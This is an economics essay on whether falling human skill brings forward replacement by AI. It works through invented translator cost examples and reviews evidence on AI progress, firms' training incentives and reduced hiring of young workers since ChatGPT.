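An employer who cares only about cost replaces a worker when AI can do the work to the same standard for less. The cost of AI includes the software, the people who check its output, and the mistakes they miss.

Suppose the Portuguese translator earns $200 a day and translates 2,000 words, so each word costs her agency 10 cents. AI translation of the same quality costs 40 cents a word, mostly because someone has to check it, and the cost per word halves every year. (All of these numbers are invented.) AI will match her price in 24 months. If her skill declines and she manages only 1,800 words a day, each word costs 11.1 cents, and AI will match that in about 22.2 months. She loses about 1.8 months of work because of the 10% decline.

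If the cost of AI halved only every ten years, the same decline would bring the date forward by about 18 months, although the date itself would be almost 20 years away. In general, if the cost halves every *T* months and a worker's productivity falls by a fraction *d*, the date moves forward by

$$\Delta t = T \log_2\frac{1}{1-d}$$

| Cost of AI halves every | 10% fall in productivity | 20% fall | 50% fall |
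|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.6 months | 1.3 months | 4 months |
| Year | 1.8 months | 3.9 months | 12 months |
| Ten years | 18 months | 39 months | 120 months |

The formula doesn't include AI's starting price, so the shift is the same whether AI initially costs twice as much as the worker or a hundred times as much.

The example assumes that the agency pays by the day. If it pays by the word, a slower translator earns less, but each word still costs the agency 10 cents, so it has no new reason to replace her. A general decline in skill could even delay replacement, because people still have to check AI translations, which become more expensive if the checkers get slower.

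### How much AI's own progress matters

These numbers lead to the strongest objection to the claim that human decline causes displacement. If AI is improving quickly, employers will replace people at almost the same time whether or not their skills decline. The main argument of Kulveit and colleagues doesn't depend on a decline, because it describes people losing influence with their skills intact.

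METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. They tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

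The estimate is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Lorica reports that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

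Even the lowest of these figures would matter more to the translator than her own decline. AI would match her price 2.2 months sooner if its cost fell 1.1 times as fast as in the example, and a year sooner if it fell twice as fast. In the second case, her 10% decline would change that date by less than a month, which an agency that reviews its contracts once a year might not notice.

However, METR measured what AI can do, not what it costs an employer to use. A better model makes translation cheaper only if the agency can buy it and then spends less on checking the translations. The comparison shows how much the date depends on AI's progress, but it can't be used to predict when any particular worker will lose her job.

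### Where human decline could still matter

AI doesn't improve equally fast at everything. METR tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In its original results, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time barely changed, though the lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of about two.

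METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America reports that AI did worse on these than on coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

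Ordinary work may be harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what AI could handle inside OpenAI and 41 times what it could handle inside Google.

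The bottom row of the table may be more accurate for work where AI improves slowly. A 20% fall in productivity could then bring replacement forward by more than three years. Human decline would matter even more if AI stopped getting cheaper. If the cost of AI translation levelled off at 10.5 cents a word, a translator who costs 10 cents would keep her job indefinitely, but one who costs 11.1 cents would lose it.

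This is a good reply to the objection, but it applies only to jobs where the decline affects a skill that AI is slow to learn and where AI's final cost falls between the worker's old cost and her new one. Slow AI progress also gives schools and employers more time to restore the skill, which makes premise 4 harder to defend.

Audiences' standards could also decline. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) that people lower their own standards to make machines seem intelligent. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Lanier pointed out that a machine might pass because it had become more intelligent or because the judge had come to expect less of people. He thought people had similarly lowered their standards for friendship by accepting a social network's list of contacts as a list of friends.

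Lower standards could bring replacement forward much more than a 10% fall in the translator's productivity would. Suppose half of the 40 cents for AI translation pays an editor to fix clumsy sentences. If readers stop minding them, the agency no longer needs the editor, and AI translation drops to 20 cents and matches the translator's price a year earlier. But the translator could also stop polishing her sentences. If that let her translate 4,000 words a day, she would cost 5 cents a word, and AI would again need 24 months to match her price. Lower standards therefore speed up replacement only if they cut the cost of AI by a larger proportion than the cost of human work.

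There is little evidence on whether falling standards are making people easier to replace. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and employment, reports that demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20–50% on online freelance platforms. Some clients may have settled for worse work, but others may have found that AI met their old standards. Researchers could test whether standards are falling by asking new groups of readers to rate the same AI translations every few years. If the ratings rose, readers would be expecting less.

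### When replacement comes before the loss of skill

Replacement can also cause a loss of skill. Beginners in many professions learn by doing work such as translating product manuals or fixing small software bugs. Employers can automate this work early because it is simple and easy to check. If they then stop hiring beginners, fewer people learn to do the harder work. Experiments on learning with AI wouldn't detect this never-skilling, because the people affected never get the job in which they would have learned.

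The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that, in a competitive labour market, a firm gains nothing by paying to teach a skill that is useful everywhere, because it must then match what rivals would pay the trained worker or lose her. Trainees therefore pay for this training themselves by accepting low wages while they learn. A firm might still hire a trainee whose simple work is worth those wages, but if AI does that work better and more cheaply, she has less to offer in return for training.

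*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that still needs people when AI fails. The firm decides how much work to give to a person who does it less well than AI. Giving the person more work lowers output now but builds skill that the firm may need later.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how weak that reason for training can be. When the AI works, it translates 90 passages a day correctly, while a trainee would translate 50. One day in ten the AI fails, and she has to do everything. For a year, the agency has her do a fifth of the work by hand even when the AI is working, which reduces correct output by an average of 7.2 passages a day. Afterwards, she can translate 70 passages correctly when the AI fails. That is 20 more than before, but only on one day in ten, so the average gain is 2 passages a day. The agency recovers the lost output only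 if she stays for another 3.6 years and keeps her skill.

If the AI failed only one day in a hundred, she would have to stay for almost 40 years for the agency to recover its investment. But if each passage missed during a failure in the original example cost the agency five times as much, the agency would recover its investment in about nine months. Firms are therefore more likely to keep training people where failures are frequent or very costly.

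In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm whose workers can't leave gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they have the most to learn. If workers can leave, the firm may invest in its stronger workers instead. Salary bands often stop firms from outbidding each other, so firms compete by offering jobs that build skill. These jobs attract people who are already almost as good as the AI. In the model, one firm can train people while an otherwise identical rival hires from the same pool. If workers give little weight to how much skill a job builds, their freedom to leave reduces training, as Becker's theory predicts.

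This is a theoretical model, so it can't show how many firms are neglecting training. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they had already seen deskilling. Some companies have responded. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI.

A shortage of experts would take years to appear. Suppose a country has 1,000 senior translators. Each year 50 retire, and 50 people who started as trainees five years earlier take their place. If agencies now hire only 25 trainees a year, the number of senior translators stays the same for five years, then falls by 25 a year, to 875 after ten years and 500 after 25. Scarcity might raise pay and encourage more people to train, but they would still need five years. If AI becomes able to do the senior translators' work in the meantime, there may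 be no shortage.

Software development shows some early signs of this problem. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) reviews 67 sources on AI in software development and lists an emerging "skill pipeline problem" among its economic effects. It cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which accepted code changes rose by 98% and time spent reviewing code rose by 91%. If experienced programmers do most of that reviewing, firms will need more of them but have less reason to hire the beginners who could replace them. However, these figures measure workload and can't show that experts are already becoming scarce.

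Displacement comes first here, as it does in the account by Hendrycks and colleagues, so human decline doesn't explain it. The lack of skilled people could still make the next generation easier to replace.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

Employers in the United States seem to be hiring fewer beginners for work that AI can do. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than they would have had if they had kept pace with the others.

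The shortfall came from reduced hiring, since young people in the exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew. We would expect this if employers were automating beginners' work and keeping their senior staff.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but they don't claim that AI caused this gap. Accounting for how many people in each occupation had degrees cut it to 9 points. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but about 2 points in a national survey, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

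Economists disagree about the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which began rising a few months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the 18-point gap barely changed when they accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and that it kept growing after rates had peaked. They also cite researchers who found that remote work explained much of the link with AI, but they did not find this when they tried to repeat the analysis on the payroll data.

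SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United States and the United Kingdom. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report effects smaller than 1% in Denmark.

None of these studies shows that low skill, rather than AI's ability, led employers to replace people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues came closest to testing this when they considered whether worse schooling during the pandemic could explain the gap in the American payroll data. They found a similar gap in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers had degrees, and concluded that worse schooling could not fully explain their results. But they had no test scores for the workers, and the pandemic disrupted the schooling of people without degrees too.

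Other findings point towards AI's ability, rather than workers' weak skills, as the main reason. The declines in young workers' employment were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Occupations where people mostly use it to support their own work did not show the same decline. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also report that when American companies adopted AI and cut junior hiring, graduates of middle-ranking universities were affected most. If low skill were the main reason, graduates of the lowest-ranked universities should have been affected most. However, a university's rank is only a rough guide to its graduates' skill, and graduates of the lowest-ranked universities may also accept lower pay.

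A defender of premise 3 could point out that experienced workers kept their jobs, and skill may well have protected them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes best for knowledge that people can learn from books, while experienced workers also have knowledge that comes only from practice. But 23-year-olds in 2016 also had little practice, and employers still hired them. To show that declining skill explains the drop in hiring, researchers would need to give the same tests to applicants from different years, then check whether employers cut hiring most where applicants' scores had fallen or where AI had improved.
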